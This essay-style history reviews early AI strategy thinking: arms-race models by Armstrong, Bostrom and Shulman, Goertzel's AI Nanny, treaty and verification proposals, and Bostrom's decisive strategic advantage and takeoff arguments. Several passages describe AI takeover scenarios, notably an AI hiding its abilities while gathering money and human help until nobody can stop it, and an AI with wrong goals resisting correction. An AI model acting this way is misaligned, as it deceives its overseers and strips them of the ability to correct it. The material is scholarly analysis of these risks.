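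The calculation assumes that the laboratories decide independently and that nobody stops one that cheats. A treaty with inspectors and penalties could change both conditions, but it would be closer to a majoritarian strategy in which most countries coerce the rest. Yudkowsky thought majoritarian strategies could work for people who had decades to pursue them. He warned that history books leave out the failed movements, which far outnumber the successful ones they record. He wrote that raising $100 million was hard but vastly easier than changing world politics.

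He argued that the choice of strategy depends on facts about AI that people can't change. If AIs improve slowly and a single bad one can't cause a global catastrophe, it may be enough for most of them to be Friendly. Researchers could copy each other's successes, and laws could require them to report how they keep their AIs safe. James Hughes had proposed something similar in a 2007 talk published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He wanted governments and computer security firms to develop detectors and countermeasures for hostile machine minds, building on the networks that already tracked computer viruses.

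If the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence decides everything that follows, it doesn't matter how well most later AIs behave. Yudkowsky called this a "first-mover effect" and thought it the most likely case. One project could then solve the problem alone, but it would have to succeed on its first attempt and before any less careful project finished.

As in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky thought it safer to prepare for the harder case. This is true of the technical work but less so of the politics, because a team that had spent years trying to get ahead of everyone else would have trouble persuading them to cooperate later.

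### Forcing a country to comply

By 2002, Bostrom had already considered what a majority should do about a country that refused to cooperate. His example, described earlier, was a coalition that attacks states rejecting limits on nanotechnological assemblers. National laws wouldn't help if a few countries with fewer scruples went ahead anyway. Paying those countries to sign a treaty might not work either, because each could hold out for a higher price even though an agreement would make everyone better off.

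Countries normally have no right to attack a state that hasn't used violence. Bostrom argued that developing such a technology without adequate regulation was itself an act of aggression, since it endangered the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He wanted people to discuss the question in advance, because democracies need some public support before they can act decisively and a visible demonstration of the danger "might itself be the end".

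Bostrom accepted force only as a last resort, and only if there was a high probability that inaction would lead to existential catastrophe. The regulation could still allow some uses of assemblers.

One objection is that the attackers would decide for themselves whether they had met these conditions, probably using secret evidence. A year after Bostrom's paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely on the claim that it had weapons of mass destruction, but searchers never found the stockpiles. An attack on a nuclear power might also start a nuclear war, which Bostrom ranked second among the causes of sudden extinction. States that expected an attack would have a reason to hide their laboratories and work faster.

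Bostrom's argument was about nanotechnology and assumed that the danger could be predicted. The same argument would be much harder to make for AI, because experts might not agree on whether a program was dangerous until it was running.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman (2009), a researcher at the Singularity Institute, examined whether states could agree to slow AI down. Several writers had already called for regulation to allow more time for safety. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat regulation, and sometimes pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman asked how far the comparison with nuclear weapons held.

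In an abstract for a later paper, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) began with how much the leader in a race could gain. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Each newcomer caught up with the basic technology before the leader could make much permanent use of its advantage. In an intelligence explosion, however, a rival a few months behind might be many technological generations behind, so the leader might be able to disarm that rival safely even if it had nuclear weapons. In 2014, Bostrom considered how large such a lead would have to be.

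They also thought the development of AI was dangerous in itself. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis confirmed it only after the tests. We therefore have little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon because it might kill everyone.

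In an AI race, everybody shares the risk of an accident, while the winner gets most of the benefit. Giving an AI more computing power would let it work faster or make many copies of itself, but people could no longer supervise it in detail. Shulman and Armstrong thought the powers most optimistic or careless about the risk were the most likely to lead. This would happen even if everyone was honest, because if ten governments estimate the same risk and make different mistakes, the one with the lowest estimate has the least reason to slow down.

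States therefore have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but Shulman and Armstrong thought an agreement would be harder to reach and enforce. Ordinary progress in AI is very useful, so restricting it to prevent a distant danger would be unpopular. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and inspectors would have to watch both throughout a country's territory. Punishment might also come too late, because a state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion could ignore sanctions.

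Early AI systems might solve some of these problems. If they gave a few powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules and then "go slow". This would help with the later steps, but people would still have to take the first one during a race.

The prospect of a race between states was also a problem for Yudkowsky's local strategy. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a LessWrong essay, argues that powerful militaries wouldn't leave AI research in private hands indefinitely. It lists some exceptions, such as an unexpected takeoff or developers who stay hidden or flee to a safe country. Otherwise, a small team might do everything right and still have its project confiscated just before it finished.

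### A mathematical model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the trade-off between speed and safety as a simple game. In it, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each has a skill *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

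Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. A team can gain at most one point by giving up all its precautions. That rarely decides the race if μ is 10, so that skill ranges from 0 to 10, but if μ is close to 0, the most reckless team nearly always wins.

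Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Assume that nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
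- Its AI becomes less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*.

The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. This gain is worth 0.005, the same amount the team loses in safety. If both had started at 0.8, the same cut would have gained 0.008, more than the loss, so they would have kept cutting.

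Five teams each choose a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Each team has a 4% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 20% if they had all chosen complete safety. Racing leaves them all worse off, but a team that took full precautions alone would almost never win.

### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own skill, or if they all know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

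| Teams | μ | *e* | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. For example, with two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, a team that knows its own skill chooses a safety level of half that skill. The most skilled team possible therefore chooses 0.5, the level every team would choose in ignorance, and any weaker team chooses less. A weak team will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by being reckless.

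If everyone's skill is public, the best team always wins, but its safety depends on how close the second-best team is. Suppose their skills are 0.8 and 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, its rival can win by choosing slightly less than 0.1, and would do so because even a small chance of success is better than losing to an enemy. The leader can prevent this by choosing 0.3. If the rival's skill were 0.75, the leader would have to go down to 0.05.

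Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because more teams then make a weak and reckless winner less likely. With μ at 10 and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The paper recommends building trust, merging projects and choosing technical approaches where recklessness gains little. Its result about information is harder to apply. Arms inspectors might reveal how close two rivals are, and in the model this knowledge can make the leader less careful. But secrecy makes it harder to build trust, as the paper acknowledges. If inspectors could check a team's precautions as well as its skill, everyone might be able to agree on a high level of safety. The paper mentions such agreements but doesn't model them.

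Armstrong and his co-authors listed some possible refinements that the model leaves out, including different levels of enmity between different teams and uncertainty about how safe an AI is. The model also assumes that every team agrees about the risk, which excludes the over-optimistic leader that Shulman and Armstrong had feared. No team can drop out, and somebody always builds the AI.

In *AI arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, readers suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that safety might help a team succeed. An AI that often does the wrong thing may be hard to sell or even to finish, so some precautions may not put a team at a disadvantage. In some later models, the leader can also share part of its technology in return for the laggard's restraint. This can work where paying the laggard would not, though in some cases only if the gap between the two is neither too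 small nor too large.

Nobody has measured μ or *e* for a real race, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The claim that hostility makes teams less careful is much more believable than any of the percentages, because it requires only that teams can gain speed by giving up safety.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel, who had rejected the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", proposed a way to pause the race. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) described a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a huge number of robots. The machine would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work, and help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly becoming more intelligent, or doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose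 if they knew about it. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, and people would use the time to work out how to build that AI well.

He argued that nobody can halt technological progress, and that small groups will be able to do more and more damage and become increasingly hard to monitor. He also thought that a permanent restriction on technology would be undesirable, and that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a self-improving AI that reliably stays Friendly. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a journal article on the same idea, he also considered a Nanny that would hold off the singularity forever.

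Most of the plan depends on the Nanny being easier to build. LessWrong's entry *Nanny AI* reports Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection that making one safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had a fair reply to part of this. A machine that doesn't rewrite itself needn't keep its goals stable through thousands of redesigns. But its programmers would still have to give it the right goals, and it would be powerful enough to make any mistake very serious. Goertzel suggested that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. Yudkowsky had used the same comparison to show how much a small improvement in a mind can change.

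Goertzel answered many objections, some more convincingly than others. He conceded that specifying the Nanny's goals was hard and had no perfect solution. He hoped that it would listen when thoughtful people told it that it had misunderstood them, but admitted that it might misunderstand the instruction to listen as well. He replied "Oops" to the objection that people might discover a fatal flaw only after switching it on.

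Goertzel thought Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power applied mainly to AIs competing with others of similar strength. Shulman and Armstrong gave a version that doesn't require competition, in which resources and protection from attack are useful for a wide variety of goals. On that version, a Nanny with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction even if it had no rivals.

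Critics also worried that the developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey them. Goertzel answered that the developers would have a reason not to, because anyone who suspected them of it might capture and torture them for the password. But honest developers could be suspected too, so honesty would not make them safer. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is more convincing.

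Goertzel saw two ways that project could start. One party could install the Nanny without asking anybody, or the most powerful governments could cooperate much more closely than they did. A party acting alone would give its rivals a strong reason to race to build their own Nanny, while governments that could cooperate that closely might be able to control dangerous AI without one.

Goertzel said that the idea irritated him and that he wanted people to look for alternatives. He explored one with Pitt in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). They thought a guarantee of Friendliness unlikely, but denied that this left only a choice between throttling AI development and plunging ahead recklessly. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, Goertzel (2023), in *Don't Shut Down AI Development*, opposed it and argued for opening up development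 instead. In the race model, openness would probably mean more teams and better information, both of which usually increase the risk. Openness might still help if sharing the technology reduced enmity enough.

### Races and treaties in 2025 and 2026

By June 2026 there were two races to compare with the model, one between a handful of companies and another between the United States and China. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes both as barely controlled and finds little sign of an arms control agreement. Under the 2013 formula, races with different structures can be equally dangerous. Two states with an enmity of 1 choose the same level of safety as five companies with an enmity of 0.4, since enmity times the number of competitors (*en*) is 2 in both cases. But the real races overlap. A government that wants its companies to beat a foreign rival has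 less reason to make them slow down, so hostility between the states could also make the companies less careful.

This supports the model's starting assumption that several teams are competing for a very large prize. It is much weaker evidence for the model's result, because testing that result would require knowing how much safety each competitor had given up because of the others.

The model also treats the race as a single decision, so it can't show what might go wrong along the way. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the greatest danger is the rapid race itself or the ambiguous period before anyone has built such an AI. A state that can't tell how close its rival is might attack too early. Better information could then prevent a war, even if it also made the leading team less careful.

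Researchers now study Shulman's verification problem in much more detail. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, discusses what inspectors would have to see, what else they would learn by looking, and whether they would detect a violation soon enough to matter. It also notes that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. In the 2013 model, too, the teams gain from an agreement only because they all believe the danger is real.

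Yudkowsky's own side has changed the most. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes that states jointly prevent the creation of superintelligence. According to its preamble, the treaty's stability depends on verifying that every party complies. Under his 2008 classification, the treaty is close to a unanimous strategy, because a single superintelligence built in secret could defeat it.

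Enforcement is meant to make up for the lack of unanimity. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on research at Yudkowsky's institute, proposes an international body to monitor AI and enforce a ban on large-scale training. It considers imposing sanctions on violators and destroying their infrastructure. This is much like Bostrom's last resort of 2002, applied to AI, and it has the same problem of who would judge the evidence. Enforcement would also be hardest against the United States and China, which Ferguson describes as racing, because both have nuclear weapons.

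## Decisive strategic advantage and how the ideas were joined in 2014

A coalition can enforce a ban, and a small team can put a benevolent AI in charge of the world, only if nobody is strong enough to stop them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) called this position a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that a project has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This idea let him connect Yudkowsky's claims about self-improving AI to his own older claims about the singleton.

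A decisive advantage has to work against everyone at once, which takes much more than a lead and more than military superiority. The Soviet Union put a man in space about a month before the United States did, which brought its leaders prestige but no power over anyone else. In the 1990s the United States could probably have defeated any other army in a conventional war, but it couldn't have conquered Russia without risking nuclear retaliation. A decisive advantage needn't be military. Bostrom imagined a country so good at propaganda that most people elsewhere would choose to disarm.

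A singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top. A project or state has a decisive advantage if it is able to create a singleton. States could also form a singleton by treaty, even if none could dominate the rest. A project with a decisive advantage might decline to use it, then lose it as its rivals catch up.

Later writers have used similar words more loosely. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and worried about China getting it. A country could gain such an advantage over its rivals and still be unable to dominate the world.

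### The American nuclear monopoly

Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Bostrom thought the United States may have had a decisive military advantage then, or been in a position to get one. He described two ways it could have used such an advantage to create a singleton.

The harsher way was to build up the American arsenal and threaten to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. Some prominent thinkers favoured launching or threatening a first strike, including von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades. The gentler way was to trade the monopoly for a stronger United Nations that had no vetoes and was the only power with nuclear weapons. The United States proposed a version of this in 1946, known as the Baruch Plan. An international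 agency would have controlled nuclear technology and uranium mining, and no great power could have vetoed its own punishment for cheating. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could easily outvote him.

It is doubtful whether the advantage was decisive. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) asked an online reading group to discuss the chapter on decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's book, and members disagreed on this point. Joshua Fox thought the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its few bombs, quickly made more and dominated the world. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. The reader added that it had good air defences and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

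The second reader was probably right about the first years. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and aeroplanes had to deliver them. It might have gained a decisive advantage by 1949 if it had built bombs as fast as it could, but it would have had to choose world domination before it could achieve it. Grace also pointed out that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that any small group inside it would have struggled to dominate the world this way. The case is therefore a poor precedent for a small AI team.

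Bostrom was more interested in why the Americans held back, and in whether an AI would do the same. Governments don't usually accept gambles like a 10% chance of ten times as much territory and a 90% chance of losing all they have. They may refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits. They can't be sure what will happen after they seize power, since revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. World conquest by nuclear war would also have caused almost unthinkable harm.

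Conspirators who think ahead have a further reason to keep to the existing rules, because they could later be excluded themselves. Suppose sixty members of a group of a hundred take power from the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could exclude the remaining fifteen.

Bostrom argued that these restraints might not apply to a superintelligence. It might value a second galaxy as much as the first, understand the consequences of a takeover better than a human would, and have no colleagues to fear. With good enough technology, it might also disarm everyone without killing anybody. An AI could therefore lack human restraints, but its programmers might still give it some, such as a goal that is easy to satisfy or a firm rule against taking power. If the American advantage was never decisive, we can learn little from the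 events of 1945 to 1949 about what people would do with a decisive advantage.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

The size of the leader's advantage depends on how fast it improves. Bostrom measured a takeoff from the "human baseline", meaning the abilities of a typical adult with the information and tools available in 2014, to an intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. He described three speeds:

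- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People have time to try different approaches, train experts and negotiate treaties.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People can respond with the institutions they already have, but they can hardly build new ones.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so almost everything depends on earlier preparations.

To estimate which was most likely, he used a simple formula:

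rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's formula, a system's intelligence improves at a rate equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance." Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If a team doubles its effort but improvements become twice as hard to find, progress continues at the same speed. Bostrom said the formula was only qualitative until someone decided how to measure its terms.

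Bostrom had several reasons to think recalcitrance might be low near the human baseline. A project could buy more computers as soon as its program worked. If a single missing insight had been holding the program back, finding it might take the AI from well below human level to far above it. Or an AI might contain a general reasoner that was improving quickly but still gave worse answers than its specialised parts. Nobody would see progress until the reasoner overtook those parts, and then the whole system would suddenly start improving.

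An AI might also make a sudden gain by reading. Bostrom imagined one that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read as fast as TextRunner, a research program that worked with 500 million web pages. It could absorb the Library of Congress within a few weeks. The gain would be sudden only if the AI reached human level before it had read the library.

Optimization power would probably rise as well, because a promising project attracts money and researchers. Later the AI reaches what Bostrom called the "crossover", where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else. His main numerical example assumes that outsiders supply a constant amount of effort, that the AI's capacity doubles every 18 months until the crossover, and that recalcitrance falls in proportion as capacity rises. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the following three take about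 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. The AI becomes a thousand times more capable just under 18 months after the crossover.

Most of this speed comes from the assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling after the crossover. If it stays constant instead, the AI only triples its capacity in the first 18 months, and the thousandfold gain takes more than 13 years. In the growth law dI/dt = c·Iᵏ, constant recalcitrance means *k* = 1, while Bostrom's example approaches *k* = 2. Both calculations also assume that an AI with twice the capacity does twice as much useful research, which nobody had tested.

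Bostrom presented his figures as an illustration. He concluded that a slow takeoff looked less likely than a fast or moderate one, but that nobody knew enough about recalcitrance to rule it out.

### How much is a six-month lead worth?

Bostrom looked at twentieth-century technology races to estimate how far ahead the leading project might be. His table covers ten countries, but the gap between the first two was what mattered most:

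| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
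| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

(The gap for the fusion bomb makes sense only if one counts the Soviet test of a true two-stage bomb in 1955 instead of the simpler design of 1953.)

Bostrom concluded that the leading project in a technology race was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. With gaps of that length, a fast takeoff would be over before a second project began its own. Several projects would probably go through a slow takeoff together, and a moderate one could go either way. His sample of past races was small, and all of them involved huge state projects that needed a lot of special equipment. He thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison for AI. British government cryptographers had kept two of the main ideas behind modern encryption secret for several years before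 academics found them independently in the 1970s.

Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next and both improve at the same steady rate. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as able as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as able, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times as able.

Even the largest of these ratios doesn't prove that the leader has a decisive advantage. It compares the leader with one rival, while world domination means overcoming everybody. A program 64 times better at writing software doesn't have 64 times as many soldiers or factories. The calculation also assumes that the follower never catches up by copying. In many of Bostrom's examples the follower had help from spies and published research, and a stolen copy of the program would immediately reduce the ratio to 1. If progress eventually reaches a limit,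 the follower reaches it six months after the leader. The leader's advantage is therefore temporary unless the leader acts in time.

A small ratio doesn't prove that the others are safe either, because growth may not be steady. Bostrom described a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it. A project with a six-month lead then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. He compared this to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap between them is small while both are climbing but grows quickly once the first is over the top.

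### From a fast takeoff to one final goal

The central argument about strategy runs through several chapters. Bostrom argued for some of its steps at length and took others more or less for granted:

| Step | Argued or assumed? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a machine with roughly human abilities | Mostly assumed, after a survey of possible routes | It might take centuries |
| Its takeoff is fast, or moderate with a late surge | Argued | Nobody had measured recalcitrance |
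| One project or AI gains a decisive advantage | Argued from past gaps between rivals | A lead in ability may not bring enough power |
| Whoever has it forms a singleton | Argued from the restraints an AI might lack | An AI might have them after all |
| The AI in control has a lasting final goal | Partly argued | It may not have a single goal to protect |
| That goal decides the future | Argued, if nobody can resist | A singleton might not last |

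Bostrom didn't give probabilities for these steps, and a reader can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the four middle steps has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 41%. At 95% each, it is about 81%.

For the fifth step, Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would have final goals, then argued, as Yudkowsky had in 2001, that it would have a reason to stop anyone from changing them. He also defended the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Together these ideas mean a machine might have enormous power and permanently use it for something people don't value.

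It matters whether the project or its AI holds the decisive advantage. The project controls the AI at first, but Bostrom thought the AI itself had the more immediate power and might turn against its makers. He described a takeover in which the AI improves itself, hides its abilities while it gets money and human help, and reveals its aims only when nobody can stop it. For a detailed example, he used Yudkowsky's story of an AI that orders proteins by email.

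Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI: amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. He defined an AI as having a superpower only if it greatly exceeds the rest of the world at the task, so at most one agent can have each superpower at a time. But he also wrote that a full superintelligence would have all six, which is true only if it has no equals. The list therefore describes what an AI could do with a decisive advantage, but can't be used to show that an AI would have one.

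Bostrom thought that a singleton nobody could resist would need surprisingly little ability to control the distant future. A patient singleton that understood existential risk and was no more intelligent than present-day humanity could postpone dangerous inventions and eventually settle much of the universe. He estimated that this would make room for at least 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives. The singleton's goal would determine whether those lives existed and whether they were happy.

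*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map on a website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, concludes only that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. Someone who gives the whole chain of reasoning a 20% chance of being right could accept this. The early plan to be the first to build a superintelligence required much more confidence in that chain, because a team that turned out to lack a decisive advantage would have sped up the race without being able to end it.

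### Where the older ideas went

Bostrom gave almost every earlier idea a place in this argument. He treated seed AI as one route to superintelligence, alongside brain emulation, biological enhancement and better-organised groups of people. Hanson's growth spurts appear at the start of the book, but Bostrom said he didn't put much weight on them. He included his own earlier worries about evolution among self-copying minds in a chapter on worlds without a singleton.

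Bostrom moved CEV into a chapter on choosing an AI's goals, separate from the chapter on how to get any goal into a machine. CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want after knowing more and reflecting together. It is the main example of what Bostrom called "indirect normativity", in which programmers give the AI a way to work out what it should value instead of a finished list. Alternatives include telling the AI to do whatever is morally right and letting it find out what that is, or telling it to do what its programmers mean.

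Bostrom defended CEV against the objection that mixing everyone's values would be like making a meal from everybody's favourite dishes. He replied that people with different tastes can still agree that food shouldn't be poisonous, and the AI would act only on that kind of agreement. He also developed the idea of a Last Judge, a reviewer who would see what the planned AI was likely to do, as predicted by a separate AI that only answers questions. The reviewer could reject the result a few times before the project had to end. The preview might catch a terrible mistake, but it would also weaken one of CEV's attractions, because rival groups might support the procedure only while each could hope that reflection would prove it right.

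Bostrom put differential technological development in the chapter on strategy, where he also revised his advice on the order in which technologies should arrive. To explain why countries develop harmful technology, he imagined an invention that brings its makers a small benefit but does greater harm to the world. If a country expects someone else to develop it anyway, it only loses the benefit by refusing. Every country can reason like this, so all of them may work on something none of them wants to exist.

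Bostrom's answer for AI was the "common good principle", that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He wanted this to become an accepted norm early, while nobody knows who will succeed and promising to share requires little sacrifice. A company might promise to distribute any profits above a trillion dollars a year to everyone on Earth. The promise would hardly affect its shareholders, since the company would almost certainly never earn that much.

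The principle is also meant to give projects less reason to race, since losing matters less if the winner will share. But it says what the winner should do without giving anyone the power to enforce it. A project with a decisive advantage could break its promise, and by definition nobody could stop it. CEV deals with this by building the sharing into the AI's goal, though everyone else would still have to trust the programmers to install it. CEV also gives people influence over the future, while a company could share its profits with everyone and still make all the decisions.

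### What had changed since 2001

In 2001 Yudkowsky planned for a private team to build the first superintelligence. Bostrom left the size of the project open. A small group or even a lone programmer might succeed if a seed AI needs only a few basic insights, while a system with many parts that must be adjusted to each other would probably need a large organisation. He also distinguished the people who build the machine from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but they answered to the army, the army to the government, and the government to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults.

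States have a much larger role in his account. He expected a government to take over any project on its territory that seemed close to success, and perhaps to steal or destroy a foreign one. But a government might notice a project too late. Even the Manhattan Project started only after extraordinary efforts by a few physicists. Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who remained sceptical long afterwards.

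Bostrom nevertheless advised activists to plan mainly for cases where governments pay little attention, even if these are less likely, because private individuals can make more difference in them. This is a reasonable way to choose what to work on, but it can leave a movement badly prepared for the more likely case.

Bostrom thought countries might build a superintelligence together, but that this would be much harder than sharing the cost of a space station. In 1986, for example, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him because the Americans wouldn't even share milking machines.

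Bostrom also took seriously a multipolar outcome, in which several powers or AI systems remain and none is supreme. If people can copy digital workers cheaply, human wages might fall below what a person needs to live. He compared people to American horses, whose numbers fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s as motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote for governments that tax the new wealth. Even a small investment might make its owner very rich, though people who had only their wages might starve.

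Such a world might still turn into a singleton. If one superintelligent power leads another by only a few days, but both do research thousands of times faster than people, the leader might make its next great discovery and use it within hours. Bostrom noted that this wouldn't work if spying sped up by the same amount. The powers might also agree to form a singleton by treaty, especially if they could jointly design an AI to enforce it and check that the AI treated them all fairly.

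Bostrom was less confident than the earlier writers. Yudkowsky had once set a deadline of 2010 and planned to buy computing time. Bostrom thought machines with human-level intelligence were only somewhat likely to arrive this century, and he warned in his preface that many of his points were probably wrong. But he thought the alternatives were worse, including the usual view that people could safely ignore the subject.

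### Early readers and their objections

The hardback of *Superintelligence* (2014) came out on 3 July 2014, according to the Oxford Martin School's page for the book. The book reached a far larger audience than the mailing lists had. The people Bostrom thanked for discussions included Yudkowsky, Hanson and Drexler, as well as Elon Musk and two founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. *Superintelligence reading group*, a LessWrong announcement made on behalf of Yudkowsky's institute, invited the public to work through about half a chapter each week.

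In the discussion of decisive strategic advantage, Fox suggested the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as examples, since in each a few hundred men with better technology had defeated an empire of millions. Others replied that European diseases had killed many of the defenders and that large numbers of local people had joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo answered years later that an AI could use allies too, for example by advising one side in a world war and ending up in charge. This is a good reply to the point about allies, but it doesn't address the diseases, and an advantage that depends on an accidental epidemic is poor evidence for what superior technology can do.

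Grace pointed out that before the crossover, most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. If so, a project can't get far ahead at this stage unless it guards its discoveries better than others guard theirs. Bostrom could answer that a project gains its lead mainly after the crossover, but his argument would then depend even more on what happens to recalcitrance at that point.

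Two readers also argued about how ability would turn into power. Diego Caleiro disputed a claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought a project could do this without outproducing the whole economy, by concentrating on the armed forces or stealing wealth faster than the world economy grew. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of the world's output. After a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, which spent nearly $2 trillion in 2014.

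Christiano thought AI looked better suited to producing things than to war, which needs a great deal of equipment and people. He thought a very successful firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to rob the world without serious consequences. But he accepted that a sudden change in which resources matter could alter this. If research ability, for instance, abruptly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find that it had 90% of them. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change would probably bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

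## Unstated premises about the technology

Unlike Christiano, the early strategists mostly didn't expect AI to develop like other technologies. Their plans depended on five premises:

| Premise | What depends on it | Did the authors notice? |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs insight more than money and computers | A small private team can build it first | Partly. Yudkowsky's first plan assumed the opposite |
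| Progress is sudden and stays inside one project | The winner can ignore everyone else | Yes. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about it at length |
| The AI is a single agent with a goal that its designers write | CEV, and most worries about wrong goals | Partly. Yudkowsky considered AIs that only answer questions, but thought they would need goals too |
| Nobody can correct the AI after its launch | The goal has to be right the first time | Yes. Yudkowsky recommended it as a cautious assumption |
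| Greater intelligence quickly brings power over people and matter | The winner can form a singleton | Partly. Yudkowsky said his route to nanotechnology was only one he could imagine |

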